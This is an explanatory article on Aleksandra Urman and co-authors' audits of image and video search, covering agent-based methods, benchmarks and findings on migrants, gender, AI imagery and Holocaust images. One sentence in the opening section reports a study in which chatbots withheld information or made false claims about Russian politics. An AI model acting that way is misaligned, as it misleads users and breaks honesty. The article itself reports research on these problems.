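# Aleksandra Urman's audits of how image and video search represent people and history

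## Who is Aleksandra Urman, and how do her search audits work?

Aleksandra Urman is a social scientist at the University of Zurich who studies political communication online and bias in web search. According to the University of Zurich's *Dr. Aleksandra Urman* page, she received her doctorate from the University of Bern in May 2020, with a dissertation on political polarization on social media, and joined Zurich's Social Computing Group that September. She studies image and video search with Mykola Makhortykh of the University of Bern, who had earlier written a dissertation on digital platforms and the memory of the Second World War, and Roberto Ulloa of GESIS, a German institute for the social sciences. The three wrote *Auditing Source Diversity Bias in Video Search Results Using Virtual Agents* (2021), which counted the websites that supply video results, and *Auditing the representation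 of migrants in image web search results* (2022), which examined how six search engines picture migrants. Urman is first author of both. She is second author of *Hey, Google, is it what the Holocaust looked like?* (2021), a study of Holocaust images led by Makhortykh. Ulloa led *Scaling up search engine audits* (2022), which describes the audit software. Urman has since audited chatbots with Makhortykh, and their paper *The silence of the LLMs* (2025) compared how ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard (later Gemini) withheld information or made false claims about Russian politics in three languages.

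An algorithm audit is a systematic test of what an algorithmic system does or produces. Search companies keep their source code and databases closed, so researchers usually have to work from the results that the engines return, as Makhortykh explains in *Algorithmic Auditing, the Holocaust, and Search Engine Bias*. In the migrant study, Urman and colleagues distinguish functionality audits, in which researchers investigate how an algorithm arrives at its outputs, from impact audits, in which they establish which outputs are most common and judge whether those outputs are biased.

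The migrant study is an impact audit, so it can document a skew in search results but cannot identify its cause. If an engine returns almost only pictures of women for the word "nurse", for example, the cause might be the ranking formula, the photographs available on the web or the past clicks of other users.

### From search box to coded image

Personalization and randomization can both distort a comparison of search results. Personalization changes results according to a user's location, history or device. Ulloa and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Google in which browsing history and location had a significant effect on results, but age and gender did not. Randomization means that two identical searches, made at the same moment under the same conditions, can return different results. Engines may vary their results on purpose, for instance in A/B tests, which *Googling the Big Lie*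 (2024) mentions. In these tests, a company shows different versions of a page to different users and compares their responses.

Urman and her colleagues used virtual agents, programs that control a browser, enter queries, scroll as a person would, and record the results. They chose agents over search engines' programming interfaces because those interfaces sometimes return different results from the ordinary web page and leave out scrolling, clicking and the browser itself. Volunteers who install tracking software behave more naturally, but it is hard to recruit a varied group of them and impossible to make them all search at the same second from the same town.

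For the migrant study, they rented 100 virtual machines (computers simulated in software) from Amazon's cloud service. All were in its Frankfurt region, the only German location on offer, because the study compared German and English queries. They installed Firefox and Chrome on each machine, and each of the 200 browsers served as one agent. Every browser had two extensions, a bot that opened a search engine, typed a query, clicked and scrolled, and a tracker that copied the code of each page and sent it to a storage server.

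The bot searched for seven words: "migrant", "immigrant", "expat", "refugee" and the German "Einwanderer" (immigrant), "Flüchtling" (refugee) and "Gastarbeiter" (guest worker). It was designed to load at least the first 30 images for each, roughly two screens. Because the engines lay out their pages differently, this took three rounds of scrolling on Google and ten on Bing. All agents began each query at the same moment, and the next query followed seven minutes later. The search routine took less than three minutes, which left time for slow pages to load. After each query the bot deleted cookies, stored site data, browsing history and cached files, so that a search for "refugee" would not affect the next one.

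The first version of the bot, released on February 26, 2020, was cruder than later versions. Ulloa and colleagues report that it could delete only the cookies and stored data that the search engine itself had placed, and that it ignored the consent banners of every engine except Yahoo. Because each agent stayed on a single engine, unusual treatment of certain internet addresses could be mistaken for that engine's general behavior. The team later made the agents rotate between engines.

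The next step was to merge the agents' results into one list for each engine and query. In the migrant study the rule was to take, for each position on the page, the image that most agents had received there. An invented example with five agents and three positions shows how this works:

| | First image | Second image | Third image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A | B | C |
| Agent 2 | A | B | C |
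| Agent 3 | A | C | B |
| Agent 4 | A | B | D |
| Agent 5 | E | B | C |
| Merged list | A | B | C |

Four of the five agents have A in first place, four have B in second and three have C in third. Images D and E drop out, although a person in the fifth agent's position would have seen E first. The merged list shows the typical page but not how much the agents' results varied. For the Holocaust images, Makhortykh describes a different rule, under which the team kept the 50 images that occurred most often anywhere in an engine's top 50. In the example, that rule would put B ahead of A, since all five agents received B. In the video study, the authors counted the websites in each agent's results separately and then averaged the counts.

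In the migrant study, the merging made very little difference. In the great majority of cases, every machine received the same images in the same order, whichever browser it used, and at most one machine deviated from the rest. Urman and colleagues contrast this with text search, where they had found that randomization noticeably altered results. For image search, the large number of agents therefore gives good assurance that each list shows what the engine was returning to a clean browser in Frankfurt at that time. Adding agents does not enlarge the sample, however, because six engines and seven queries yield 42 lists of about 30 images each, or some 1,260 images at most.

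Three trained coders then classified the images by hand. They recorded how many people, if any, each image showed, whether their faces were visible, their apparent race, sex and age group, and any religious symbols, work, protest or border crossing. The authors rejected automatic image recognition because such systems have produced biased classifications, of gender for example, and would have added their own errors to the results. Agreement between the coders was at least "substantial" on the usual scale in every category, and they settled the remaining differences by discussion. They used simplified categories, sorting people by appearance into white or non-white and women or men, and the authors acknowledge that appearance is an imperfect guide to race or sex. For the Holocaust images, the team instead identified each image by matching it against the online collections of the United States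 Holocaust Memorial Museum or, where that failed, tracing it with reverse image search.

### What counts as a skewed result

A count of images shows bias only against some benchmark, a standard of what the results ought to look like. The studies use three.

Population statistics are the most demanding standard of comparison. If official figures give the share of women or children in a group, researchers can compare it with the share in the images. Urman and colleagues did so where they could, using figures for Germany. The comparison is rough. Germany publishes no statistics on the race of its foreign residents, so the researchers estimated it from region of origin, assuming that people from Europe are mostly white and people from Asia mostly non-white. An English query such as "immigrant" can also return photographs from any country, so the German population may not be the right comparison.

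The comparison is also difficult because the statistics count people, while the coders counted images that contain at least one person of a given kind. Children under 15 made up 27.4 percent of refugees in Germany in 2019, but about 72 percent of photographs showing four randomly chosen refugees would include at least one child. The two percentages are comparable only where most images show a single person.

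Where no statistics existed, the authors compared search results with patterns known from research on news media, such as the finding that American news images seldom show migrants at work. They compared general tendencies rather than exact numbers because the media studies came from other countries and periods and used other methods. This comparison can show that search results resemble news coverage, but not whether that coverage is accurate. The resemblance also doesn't show that the search engine added anything, because many of the images may have come from news sites. The authors did not trace the sources of the images and recommend that later audits do so.

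Makhortykh points out that skew is easy to define for the share of women in an occupation but much harder to define for the remembrance of historical events. The Holocaust involved more than 44,000 sites of incarceration, and no statistic determines how many images each should receive. The Holocaust study therefore measures how strongly the results concentrate on a few sites or themes, without comparing them to an outside standard. This can show that one camp crowds out the others, but calling that unfair requires a further argument about what the public ought to see, and historians and museum curators could reasonably disagree about it.

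Comparing engines partly fills the gap. Ulloa and colleagues recommend it when baselines are hard to establish, and the video study relies on it heavily. If five engines search the same web and one returns quite different results, the way that engine selects results is a likely reason. The comparison doesn't show which engine is closer to the truth, and it can't detect a skew that all of them share.

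### When the team collected the data

The video study gives its date as February 26, 2020. Makhortykh gives the same date for the Holocaust images, but *Does it get better with time?* (Makhortykh, Urman and colleagues, 2024) gives February 27. The first data collection listed in the engineering paper, dated February 27, 2020, involved 120 queries by 200 agents on six engines. At seven minutes a query, that takes 14 hours, so the collection could easily have begun on one day and ended on the next, which would explain the difference.

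The migrant article gives no collection date. Its design of 200 agents, one region, six engines and two browsers matches only two entries in the list, the run of February 27, 2020 and its repetition on October 30, 2020. Both used far more than the article's seven queries, so the migrant terms were presumably part of a longer list of queries. The authors consulted web sources for the article in August and early October, before the repetition. This makes the February run slightly more likely, but the date remains an inference.

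### Limits of the design

All three studies used few queries. The migrant study used seven single-word queries, which excluded "asylum seeker", and only the masculine forms of the German nouns. The Holocaust study covered one event in two languages. The video study covered 31 topics, each in English and Russian.

The agents also searched from one place. Ulloa and colleagues cite research finding that Google's results differed more the farther apart the searchers were, so findings from Frankfurt may not hold in Warsaw or Chicago. Later audits have used agents in several locations. *Googling the Big Lie*, for example, used 360 agents, with 120 in each of three locations.

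The audits use clean browsers to make the engines comparable, but most people search with a history, which was one of the two factors that changed Google's results in the experiment mentioned above. The agents' behavior was also scripted, and engines sometimes detected it. In the video study, the Russian search engine Yandex blocked so many agents that on average 17 of 34 completed a query. Ulloa and colleagues concede that nobody outside the companies knows whether human habits, such as letting the mouse rest on a result, influence what an engine returns.

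Most of the findings describe a single moment. *Novelty in news search* (2022), which followed news results through the 2020 American election, concludes that "scattered snapshots might miss the big picture." The warning applies less strongly to the Holocaust images, because news results change faster than pictures of past events. The team also ran a second audit of the Holocaust images in March 2021.

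Several of these limits are common in the field. In *WEIRD Audits?*, Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) reviewed 176 peer-reviewed audits of online platforms, in a version covering papers up to the end of 2024. The most common method, used in 87 audits, was to collect results without modeling any particular user, as the clean browsers do. Search was the most studied domain, with 78 audits, and 67 examined Google. Only nine included Yandex and four included Baidu, the leading Chinese engine. One hundred audits covered the United States and 24 covered Germany. English was used in 132, German in 15 and Russian in nine.

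By that measure, the migrant, Holocaust and video studies cover more engines and languages than most audits, and their use of clean browsers is typical. The reviewers did not record how many audits rely on data from a single date, though Makhortykh and colleagues observe that many studies of how search engines present the past do. Of the 38 reviewed audits that dealt with gender, 32 treated it as binary, and five of the 17 that dealt with race used only two groups. Urman and colleagues call this overly simplistic, a criticism that also applies to the migrant study, which coded race in two categories.

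## How does image search portray migrants, women and men?

In the migrant study, searches for words with nearly the same meaning returned pictures of very different people. On average across the six engines, 96 percent of the people shown for "migrant" appeared non-white, compared with 53 percent for "expat" and 31 percent for "Einwanderer", the German word for immigrant. Urman and colleagues conclude that search engines reproduce the racial and gender biases of Western news media. Some of their results support this, but others rest on comparisons that are weaker than they appear.

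The authors took their coding categories from research on news coverage. They recorded whether faces were visible because viewers feel more compassion for identifiable individuals than for a faceless crowd. They separated pictures of one person, small groups of two to eight and larger groups because experiments had found that people judge immigrants more favorably when they see them as individuals. They counted headscarves as Muslim symbols but acknowledged that not every woman who wears one is Muslim.

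For race, coders marked each image as showing people who appeared white, people who appeared non-white, or both, with a fourth code for images where they could not tell. The authors defend the two-way division by arguing that news media divide people the same way and that finer ethnic distinctions are hard to make from a photograph. The division is still hard to apply to people from Syria or Turkey, who make up a large part of the groups in question and whom some observers could see as white and others as non-white.

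Almost all the percentages below exclude images without people. This matters most for "expat", where only about half the images showed anyone. That left roughly 15 of about 30 images per engine, so one image could change an engine's result by about seven percentage points.

### Who appears in the pictures

For every query except "expat" and "Einwanderer", the average non-white share was around 80 percent or higher. Baidu's shares were lower than the other engines'. The authors suggest that this is because Baidu is the only engine in the study based in a country where white people are the outsiders, and warn that it may handle English and German queries differently from Chinese ones. Google returned many more non-white people for "Einwanderer" than the other engines did, and the authors have no explanation for this.

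Men dominated the results for "migrant", "Gastarbeiter" (guest worker) and "Flüchtling" (refugee) on every engine. The two German nouns are grammatically masculine, which could have skewed the results. But "Einwanderer" (immigrant) is also masculine and returned mostly men on only three engines, so the authors doubt that grammar explains the whole imbalance. They compare the sex ratios with research on news media, not official figures, so the finding that women are underrepresented assumes roughly equal numbers of women and men.

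The article's conclusion also lists women as overrepresented for "refugee". The results section reports this only for Google.

Children appeared in 77 percent of the images for "refugee", 33 percent for "Flüchtling" and 5 percent for "Gastarbeiter". Religious symbols were much more common for "refugee" than for other queries. More than 95 percent of the symbols related to Islam, and most were headscarves.

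### Crowds, work and protest

All seven queries were singular, but on the Western engines large groups dominated the results for every query except "expat" and "Flüchtling". Yandex and Baidu showed single people more often, though usually in fewer than half of the images.

Few images showed people at work. The averages were 35 percent for "Gastarbeiter" ("guest worker"), between 22 and 35 percent for "expat" and "Flüchtling" ("refugee"), and about 10 percent or less for most other queries. The authors see a parallel with American news media, which also seldom picture migrants at work. However, the study had no comparison query such as "citizen" or "resident", so it can't show whether images of migrants differ in this respect from images of people in general.

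Images of protests were common only for the query "immigrant", where their median share across engines was 40 percent. In 57 percent of these images, the demonstrators supported immigration. Many of them may not have been immigrants. Because coders recorded everyone they could see, the figures on race, sex and group size for this query describe demonstrators as well as immigrants.

The search results differed in two ways from what earlier studies had found in news media. American media often emphasize illegal border crossings, but only a few images in the search results showed a crossing of any kind. The highest median was 11 percent, for "Einwanderer", and there were none for "expat" or "Gastarbeiter". Faces were also visible more often than in Australian news pictures of asylum seekers, especially for "refugee", "Flüchtling" and "Gastarbeiter". Where faces were hard to make out, it was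 because the crowd was large, and coders found none that had been deliberately blurred. These results suggest that search engines do not simply copy the habits of the press.

### Do the figures show bias?

The claim that image search overrepresents children among refugees is based on comparing the share of images that include a child (77 percent) with the share of refugees who are children (27.4 percent). If the people in a picture were drawn at random from the refugee population, a picture of *n* people would include a child with probability 1 − (1 − 0.274)ⁿ.

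The same formula applies to race. The authors estimate that about 70 percent of Germany's foreign population comes from Europe, which under their assumptions means that about 30 percent is non-white. The table gives the expected percentages for pictures with different numbers of people. The authors count nine or more people as a large group.

| People in the picture | At least one child | At least one non-white person |
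|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 47% | 51% |
| 4 | 72% | 76% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 9 | 94% | 96% |

A set of pictures with four or five refugees each would therefore be expected to reach about 77 percent even if children were not overrepresented. Large groups dominated the results for "refugee" on Western engines, so the expected figure could be higher. By the same reasoning, the 33 percent for "Flüchtling" may mean the German query returned too few children.

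The calculation unrealistically assumes that the people in a picture are independent of one another, but photographers often show men traveling together or children playing together. This grouping puts the children into fewer pictures and lowers the expected percentages. The published figures therefore do not establish that children are overrepresented. To settle the question, coders would have to count the children and adults in each image.

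The race comparison has the same weakness. The article's text describes its race figures as shares of people, but the chart's caption describes them as shares of images, and the coders assigned race to whole images. The effect of group size depends on how pictures showing both white and non-white people were counted. If they were counted as non-white, 96 percent of random groups of nine would be too, the same figure as for "migrant". If they were left out, group size could not explain the result.

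It is also less reasonable to assume independence for race than for age, because people who migrate or live together often come from the same region. If everyone in each picture had the same background, the expected share would be 30 percent regardless of group size. The finding that "migrant" returned disproportionately non-white people is therefore more secure than the one about children, provided Germany's foreign population is a suitable benchmark for an English word. For refugees, the authors conclude that the racial mix in the images roughly matched the refugee population in Germany.

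Image results for "expat" and "migrant" can be compared without a population benchmark. "Expat" could in principle describe any of these migrants, yet it returned a far lower share of non-white people than "migrant" did. The authors note that this matches how English speakers use the two words. An engine that matched pictures to their captions would reproduce the difference without adding any bias of its own.

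### Three ways to correct the results

Urman and colleagues consider three policies for search engines, drawn from Matthew Kay and colleagues' 2015 study of occupations in Google image results. The policies are to leave stereotyped results alone, adjust them to match reality, or balance them so that different groups appear equally.

They reject the first because migrants are already targets of right-wing populist politicians, and stereotyped results could add to racial profiling and discrimination. They accept the second in theory but consider it impractical. Good statistics on migrant groups are hard to find and soon go out of date, and an engine would have to match age, sex, race and other attributes at once. Many photographs also belong to a particular news story or charity report, so nobody chose them to represent a population.

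The remaining option is balancing, which the authors consider feasible. For example, an engine could answer the query "migrant" by quietly combining results for "high-skilled migrant" and "low-skilled migrant". They point out that Google has changed racially biased results before, and that its researchers have proposed ways to measure how diverse a set of results is.

In *Perceptions in Pixels*, Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) describe experiments in which altered image results shifted people's estimates of the gender balance in an occupation by about 7 percent. They also note that people rate results more highly when the pictures match gender stereotypes, so users might at first consider balanced results worse.

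A more basic objection is that balance can misrepresent a group. If most refugees in Germany are non-white, a page showing half of them as white would be less accurate than the one the engines returned in the study. Someone also has to decide which characteristics to balance. An equal mix of high-skilled and low-skilled migrants could give a false idea of how common each is, and users could not tell that the mix reflected a policy. Urman and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with balancing opinions, because giving equal space to claims that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19 could harm public health. They propose starting with queries about people, particularly marginalized groups, but an inaccurate picture of a population matters most for those queries.

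### Women and men in results for "person"

Balance is easier to defend for a word such as "person", which does not refer to a particular population. In *Representativeness and face-ism*, Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022) tested how often Google, Bing, Yandex and Baidu showed women and men for this query and for "intelligent person". In March 2021, they ran 240 agents from London, Ohio and northern California and collected the first 100 images for each query. They used Amazon's image recognition software to classify faces as female or male, and an assistant checked the output. They kept only images with a single face, so the share of images equals the share of people, unlike in the migrant figures.

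The paper reports its results as odds ratios, in which 1 means equal numbers and a value below 1 means fewer women. These are easy to misread. The ratio for "intelligent person" on Google is 0.19, but the accompanying chart shows about 30 percent women and 70 percent men, or one woman for every 2.3 men. The two agree if the authors divided the odds that an image shows a woman (0.3/0.7) by the odds that it shows a man (0.7/0.3), which gives 0.18. Each published ratio would then be the square of the ratio of women to men. The paper's note that Bing was four times as likely to show a man for "person" would overstate a difference of about two to one. Converted in this way, the approximate shares of women are:

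| Engine | "person" | "intelligent person" |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 53% | 30% |
| Bing | 32% | 28% |
| Yandex | 17% | 24% |
| Baidu | 68% | 46% |

Google's image results for "person" showed nearly equal shares of women and men, and the small difference was not statistically significant. Adding "intelligent" to the query removed that balance. Ulloa and colleagues interpret this as a sign that any correction by Google was superficial. On Yandex, the adjective slightly raised the share of women, which was very low without it.

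The authors also measured "face-ism", the tendency of pictures to emphasize men's faces and show more of women's bodies. Earlier research had found that viewers rate people as more intelligent and ambitious when the face takes up more of the picture. The measure is the height of the head divided by the height of the visible body, so a portrait scores higher than a full-length photograph. On Google, women's average score was 0.06 below men's for "person" and 0.20 below for "intelligent person". In searches for "woman" and "man", women again scored lower on Google (by 0.03) and Bing (by 0.08), but men scored lower on Yandex.

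Women fared worse in 13 of 24 comparisons of representation and facial prominence, men fared worse in four, and seven showed no significant difference. The significance tests probably overstate the certainty of these results because many of the roughly 30,000 images the agents retrieved were the same pictures found from different locations, in different browsers or on different dates. The software had only 4,039 distinct images to classify.

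Text results can disadvantage women too. In *Foreign beauties want to meet you*, Urman and Makhortykh (2022) found that over 80 percent of the ads Google showed on searches for national, ethnic and religious groups appeared on queries about women, and most of them promoted dating sites. *Invisible in Search?* (2025) extends the study of gender in image results to Holocaust victims.

### How search engines picture artificial intelligence

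Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2021), in *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI*, applied similar coding to a subject with no race or sex. On February 27, 2020, 200 agents in Frankfurt searched six engines for "artificial intelligence". Two coders classified the first 30 results in blocks of ten. They counted robots made of white material as white, following earlier writing on the whiteness of AI in popular culture.

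On most engines, more than 90 percent of the images contained something human, usually a humanoid figure or a diagram of a brain. Many of these had no identifiable race, especially among the Western engines' top results. When an image did suggest a race, it was almost always white. Non-white figures appeared only on Yandex and Baidu, where nearly all of them were developers or users of AI, and only two images showed the AI itself with black or brown skin.

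The results were less skewed by sex. Most AI figures were sexless. Western engines showed almost no male figures, and female figures rarely exceeded 10 percent of a block of results. Yandex and Baidu showed more male figures than female ones. The coders found no overly sexualized female AI, although such characters are common in Western films.

No benchmark exists for what AI should look like, so Makhortykh and colleagues treated any unequal visibility as a sign of bias. They state that their findings are not enough to call the search mechanism racially biased. They suggest that engines chose images largely by the surrounding text and favored established websites, where white robots are standard illustrations. Each block held only 10 to 16 distinct images after merging, so one more picture could change a percentage considerably.

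### What people search for

Researchers chose the queries in all of these audits, so the audits don't show how often people enter them. Gleason and colleagues collected 54,070 different image searches from 643 American internet users. Only 1,481 of these, or about 3 percent, were open-ended searches for people, such as "tuxedo" or "stretching", whose results could show almost anyone. This count excludes celebrity names and queries that specified a race or gender. Fashion accounted for more than 30 percent of the open-ended searches.

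The authors repeated the searches on Google and Bing in August 2022 and had workers label the people in the first 15 results for a sample of 220 queries. They gave each labeled person in a picture equal weight, so one child in a group of three counted as a third of the image. This makes the averages much easier to compare with population figures. Women and men appeared in roughly equal numbers. About two-thirds of the people had one of the three lightest skin tones on a ten-point scale, and more than 80 percent appeared to be 40 or younger.

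Open-ended searches are rare, which limits how many people see skewed results by searching for "migrant" or "person". The results can still do harm, because a teacher or journalist who picks a picture from them can pass it on to a much larger audience. The 3 percent is also a share of distinct queries, not of all searches. Four-fifths of the participants were white, and all of them lived in the United States.

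### Later audits of migration

Later work has mostly moved from pictures to text, video and generated answers. *How Information Retrieval Systems Construct and Amplify Immigration Narratives* isolates the effect of ranking, which the migrant study could not do. It ranks the same pool of passages in two ways, using 1,142 immigration queries from MS MARCO, a standard dataset for testing search systems. With a traditional word-matching method, 5.2 percent of the top ten passages were hostile to immigrants. When a neural network reordered the pool, that share rose slightly, to 5.7 percent, and the share of favorable passages fell from 1.8 to 1.5 percent. A language model labeled the passages, and human checkers agreed with 82 percent of the hostile labels they examined.

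By contrast, *Is Google Liberal on Immigration?* (Olsson, Madison and Ekström, 2025) found that Google's text results in Sweden showed a significantly positive attitude toward immigration overall. Five raters assessed the top 30 results for eight terms. *Does Google Search favor a liberal view on immigration?* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the researchers collected these results in November 2020 and that the first links were almost always neutral pages, such as government sites and encyclopedias. This doesn't contradict the image findings, because a sympathetic article can include a stereotyped photograph.

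Eticas Foundation's *Auditing YouTube. Social media's treatment of migrants* describes YouTube as showing migrants mainly as non-white people crossing borders. Border crossings were rare in the image results, so findings from one kind of search may not apply to another. Google Images has also changed since 2020. *From authority to similarity* (2026) examines how Google has used computer vision, software that analyzes the picture itself, to transform its search.

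For *From search to imaginary*, Martins-Rodal and López Bolás (2026) took ten common Spanish-language questions about refugees and, in September 2025, asked Gemini, Google's AI model, to make an image for each. Gemini refused one request, about a massacre in Bolivia. The images it made relied on familiar symbols: maps for questions about numbers, flags for legal definitions, war scenes for the causes of flight and exaggerated disasters for environmental refugees. The researchers treat the images as a qualitative sample and draw no statistical conclusions. Their prompts asked for an image "to include in content about" each question, which may have encouraged Gemini to produce stock illustrations.

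## What does image search show of the Holocaust?

Image search can mislead people about the Holocaust by returning pictures that misrepresent it or have nothing to do with it, or by returning genuine pictures that cover only a small part of it. In a 2021 article in the journal *First Monday*, Makhortykh and colleagues call both problems "search malperformance", meaning results that can misinform users. They examined image results from six search engines for queries in English and Russian and found antisemitic and denialist content, misattributed photographs, and a disproportionate focus on some aspects of the Holocaust.

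In an earlier conference paper, *Hey, Google, Is it What the Holocaust Really Looked Like?*, Makhortykh and Urman (2021) sorted the problems into misattribution, trivialization, revisionism and over-representation. A historian can settle whether a photograph is misattributed by tracing it, but no such check exists for over-representation.

After identifying each photograph, the team recorded whether it related to the Holocaust, which aspect it showed (deportation, murder or commemoration, for example) and which site it came from. The English query was "Holocaust". German uses the same word, and the agents searched from Frankfurt, so the results may have included pictures from German-language pages.

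### Pictures of other events

In his post on the audit, Makhortykh reports that between 6 and 35 percent of each engine's 50 images for "Holocaust" in the February 2020 data were unrelated to it. Baidu's share was especially high, and many of its unrelated images concerned death metal or exploitation films. In *AI and the Holocaust*, a report for UNESCO, Makhortykh (2024) adds that none of Baidu's top 50 images for the Russian query related to the Holocaust. He links such failures to data voids, in which a system has too little relevant material, for instance in a particular language.

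The errors on the other engines were harder to spot than film posters because most were photographs of other real atrocities, such as the suppression of the Mau Mau uprising in Kenya in the 1950s. Several engines prominently displayed a genuine photograph of children behind barbed wire, but it shows Russian children in a Finnish-run transition camp in Petrozavodsk. Makhortykh worries that journalists and others without detailed knowledge of the history will use such pictures to inform the public.

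### Antisemitic and denialist content

In 2020, people who searched Google for "Jewish baby stroller" were likely to see pictures of portable ovens. According to Makhortykh's UNESCO report, antisemitic trolls had probably worked together to promote these pictures through fringe websites. Google replied that its systems largely matched the words in a query to the words next to images on web pages. Because no such product existed, the closest matches were pages with hateful content.

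The same mechanism could explain the Petrozavodsk photograph, if enough websites captioned it as a picture of the Holocaust. It explains antisemitic images in results for "Holocaust" itself less well, because museums, archives and news sites supply many genuine pictures for that word.

In a conference paper on six search engines in 2020 and 2021, Makhortykh and colleagues found that antisemitic content was more visible when the query was in Cyrillic script.

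The UNESCO report also states that on Yandex and Bing, between 8 and 14 percent of the top ten results for the Cyrillic query promoted Holocaust denial in 2020 and 2021, while the Latin-script query returned none in 2021. These figures come from a separate study and probably describe text results, so they don't show how much denialist material appeared in image search. Eight percent of ten results is less than one, which suggests that the researchers averaged over many agents.

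### Differences between engines and languages

Commemoration and the liberation of the camps were the two themes common to the engines in the *First Monday* study. In the English-language data, Western engines concentrated on historical events such as arrests, deportations and liberation. Yandex and Baidu mostly showed monuments and museums, particularly the Auschwitz-Birkenau museum and Berlin's Memorial to the Murdered Jews of Europe. Only Google and Baidu returned pictures of Jewish life before the war, and they returned few.

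The language of the query could affect the results as much as the choice of search engine. On Bing, more than 30 percent of the top 50 images for the Russian query showed murdered victims, compared with less than 3 percent for the English query. On Google, historical photographs of liberated camps made up 40 percent of the English results and 22 percent of the Russian ones.

Urman, Makhortykh and colleagues (2023), in *Constants and Variables*, add that the Cyrillic query returned more pictures of present-day memorial sites on Google and Yandex. It also returned some camps missing from the Latin-script results, including Ravensbrück on Google and Mauthausen on Bing. Auschwitz dominated the results in both scripts.

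Makhortykh argues that such differences could fragment the memory of the Holocaust, because users of different engines would form different ideas of it. This remains a hypothesis, since the audits did not test what users learned from the results. At least one of the differences was short-lived. Pictures of the consequences of mass murder were one of the largest categories in Bing's Latin-script results by March 2021, after being absent a year earlier.

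### What changed between 2020 and 2021

*Does it get better with time?*, by Makhortykh and colleagues, compared Google, Bing and Yandex results for the Latin-script query in February 2020, using 33 or 34 agents per engine, and in March 2021, using 20 per engine. The share of images related to the Holocaust was already high in 2020, when Bing had the lowest at 91 percent. It rose in 2021, reaching 100 percent on Bing and Yandex.

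Over the same period, the share of historical photographs among the relevant images fell from 98 to 85 percent on Bing and from 85 to 60 percent on Google. It rose on Yandex but stayed lower than on the other two engines. The authors counted a photograph as historical if it was taken during the Holocaust or immediately after the liberation of the camps.

Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that search engines favored news sites, which illustrate articles about commemorations with recent photographs. They also mention the use of search engines to promote tourism to Holocaust sites, but they did not test either explanation.

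With about 50 images per engine, the drop amounts to roughly a dozen pictures on Google and six or seven on Bing. Two dates are too few to tell a lasting trend from ordinary fluctuation. The findings on which aspects of the Holocaust the pictures showed are even less certain, because two coders labeled the 2020 images and only one labeled those from 2021.

In both years, the search results included few pictures of ghettos, daily life in the camps or survivors' lives after the war, and Google and Bing showed only a few perpetrators.

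### Auschwitz and the other killing centers

Auschwitz's share of the images on Bing rose from 46 percent in 2020 to 55 percent in 2021. In 2021 it was 72 percent on Yandex and 76 percent on Google. These are almost certainly shares of the images that show camps, not of all the images on the page. In his post on the 2020 data, Makhortykh says that Auschwitz supplied more than half of the camp-related results on every engine except Bing. The 2020 figures follow the same pattern in the later chapter, which describes this part of the analysis as a comparison of extermination and concentration camps.

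Other publications present the figure as a share of all results. Urman and colleagues write that Auschwitz accounted for 60 to 80 percent of "outputs" and that Bing in 2020 was the only exception, but the later figure of 55 percent for Bing in 2021 is also outside that range. The UNESCO report gives the same range for "the top image results", and the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) repeats this in *New UNESCO report warns that Generative AI threatens Holocaust memory*.

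If half of Google's 50 images showed camps, 76 percent of the camp images would be 19 pictures, or 38 percent of all 50.

To help judge the concentration on Auschwitz, the table below gives the number of Jews murdered at each of the five main killing centers, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM). The last column describes the results for the Latin-script query.

| Killing center | Jewish victims | Share of the five | Images in the audits |
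|---|---|---|---|
| Auschwitz | about 1,000,000 | 37% | 46 to 76% of camp images on Google, Bing and Yandex |
| Treblinka II | about 925,000 | 35% | a few, on three of six engines in 2020 |
| Belzec | about 435,000 | 16% | none in 2021 |
| Sobibor | at least 167,000 | 6% | none |
| Chełmno | at least 152,000 | 6% | none |

An older version of the USHMM table gives at least 167,000 for Chełmno, which leaves Auschwitz's share at 37 percent.

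On Google in 2021, Auschwitz's share of camp images was about twice its share of the deaths. This understates the imbalance, because the camp images also include Bergen-Belsen, Buchenwald, Dachau and Ebensee, which were not among the five killing centers. Without those camps, Auschwitz would account for nearly all the images. Treblinka hardly appeared, although almost as many Jews died there as at Auschwitz.

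The number of deaths at a site is still an imperfect guide to how many pictures of it a search engine should return, because some sites left far less to photograph. Auschwitz was a concentration camp as well as a killing center. Many prisoners survived it, and much of the site still stands as a museum. The Germans dismantled Treblinka, Belzec and Sobibor during the war. According to Holocaust Denial on Trial, Odilo Globocnik, who ran the three camps, also ordered the destruction of most of their records.

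The comparison also leaves out more than half of the victims. About 2.7 million of the six million Jewish victims died at the five killing centers. Many of the others died in mass shootings in Eastern Europe, and the 2020 audit found only one or two pictures of the shooting sites across all six engines.

Makhortykh and colleagues give further reasons for the prominence of Auschwitz, including its place in popular culture and the photographs that visitors post online. The number of deaths at a camp does not alone determine how often it appears in search results. Ebensee was a relatively small camp, but it appeared often because the press had made pictures of its liberated prisoners famous.

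Two accounts of the 2020 data conflict over Belzec. Makhortykh's post reports that none of the six engines returned images of Belzec, Sobibor or Chełmno. The later chapter uses results for the same query from three of those engines. It describes Sobibor and Chełmno as absent altogether, but says Belzec "disappeared from search outputs after 2020", which implies that it appeared in the 2020 results. The team may have identified a picture differently when it returned to the data, but neither text explains the difference. Both are consistent with Belzec being absent in 2021.

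Makhortykh and colleagues concede that whether the focus on Auschwitz is a fault depends on what people expect search engines to do. The neglect of other extermination camps is a concern if search engines should inform users about the diversity of Holocaust remembrance, but it is to be expected if they should lead users to the places most people already associate with the Holocaust. Urman and colleagues likewise ask whether search engines should repeat existing gaps in public knowledge or try to narrow them.

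The second expectation is hard to defend when a student searches for "Holocaust" to learn what happened. Fifty images cannot show all 44,000 sites of incarceration, but they could include the other four killing centers, at least through photographs of their memorials.

### Who appears as a Holocaust victim?

The audits of 2020 and 2021 classified events and places but did not analyze the people in the pictures. In *Invisible in Search?* (November 2025), Makhortykh, Tobias Rohrbach and Maryna Sydorova studied how Google represents the victims. They searched for "Holocaust victim" and "Holocaust victims", translated into the local languages, from 35 locations simulated with a virtual private network (VPN). They collected the top 50 results of each search by hand, 4,381 images in all. They used Amazon's image recognition software to estimate the sex, age and facial expression of the people shown,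 and a language model from Cohere to classify whether a picture showed people in the context of atrocity, meaning dead, imprisoned, or being arrested or deported.

Research on museums and press photographs had found that they emphasize women and children as victims. Urman and her co-authors therefore expected Google to show more women and more children than adult men. They also expected most pictures to show victims outside the context of atrocity, because museums increasingly present victims' lives before and after the Holocaust.

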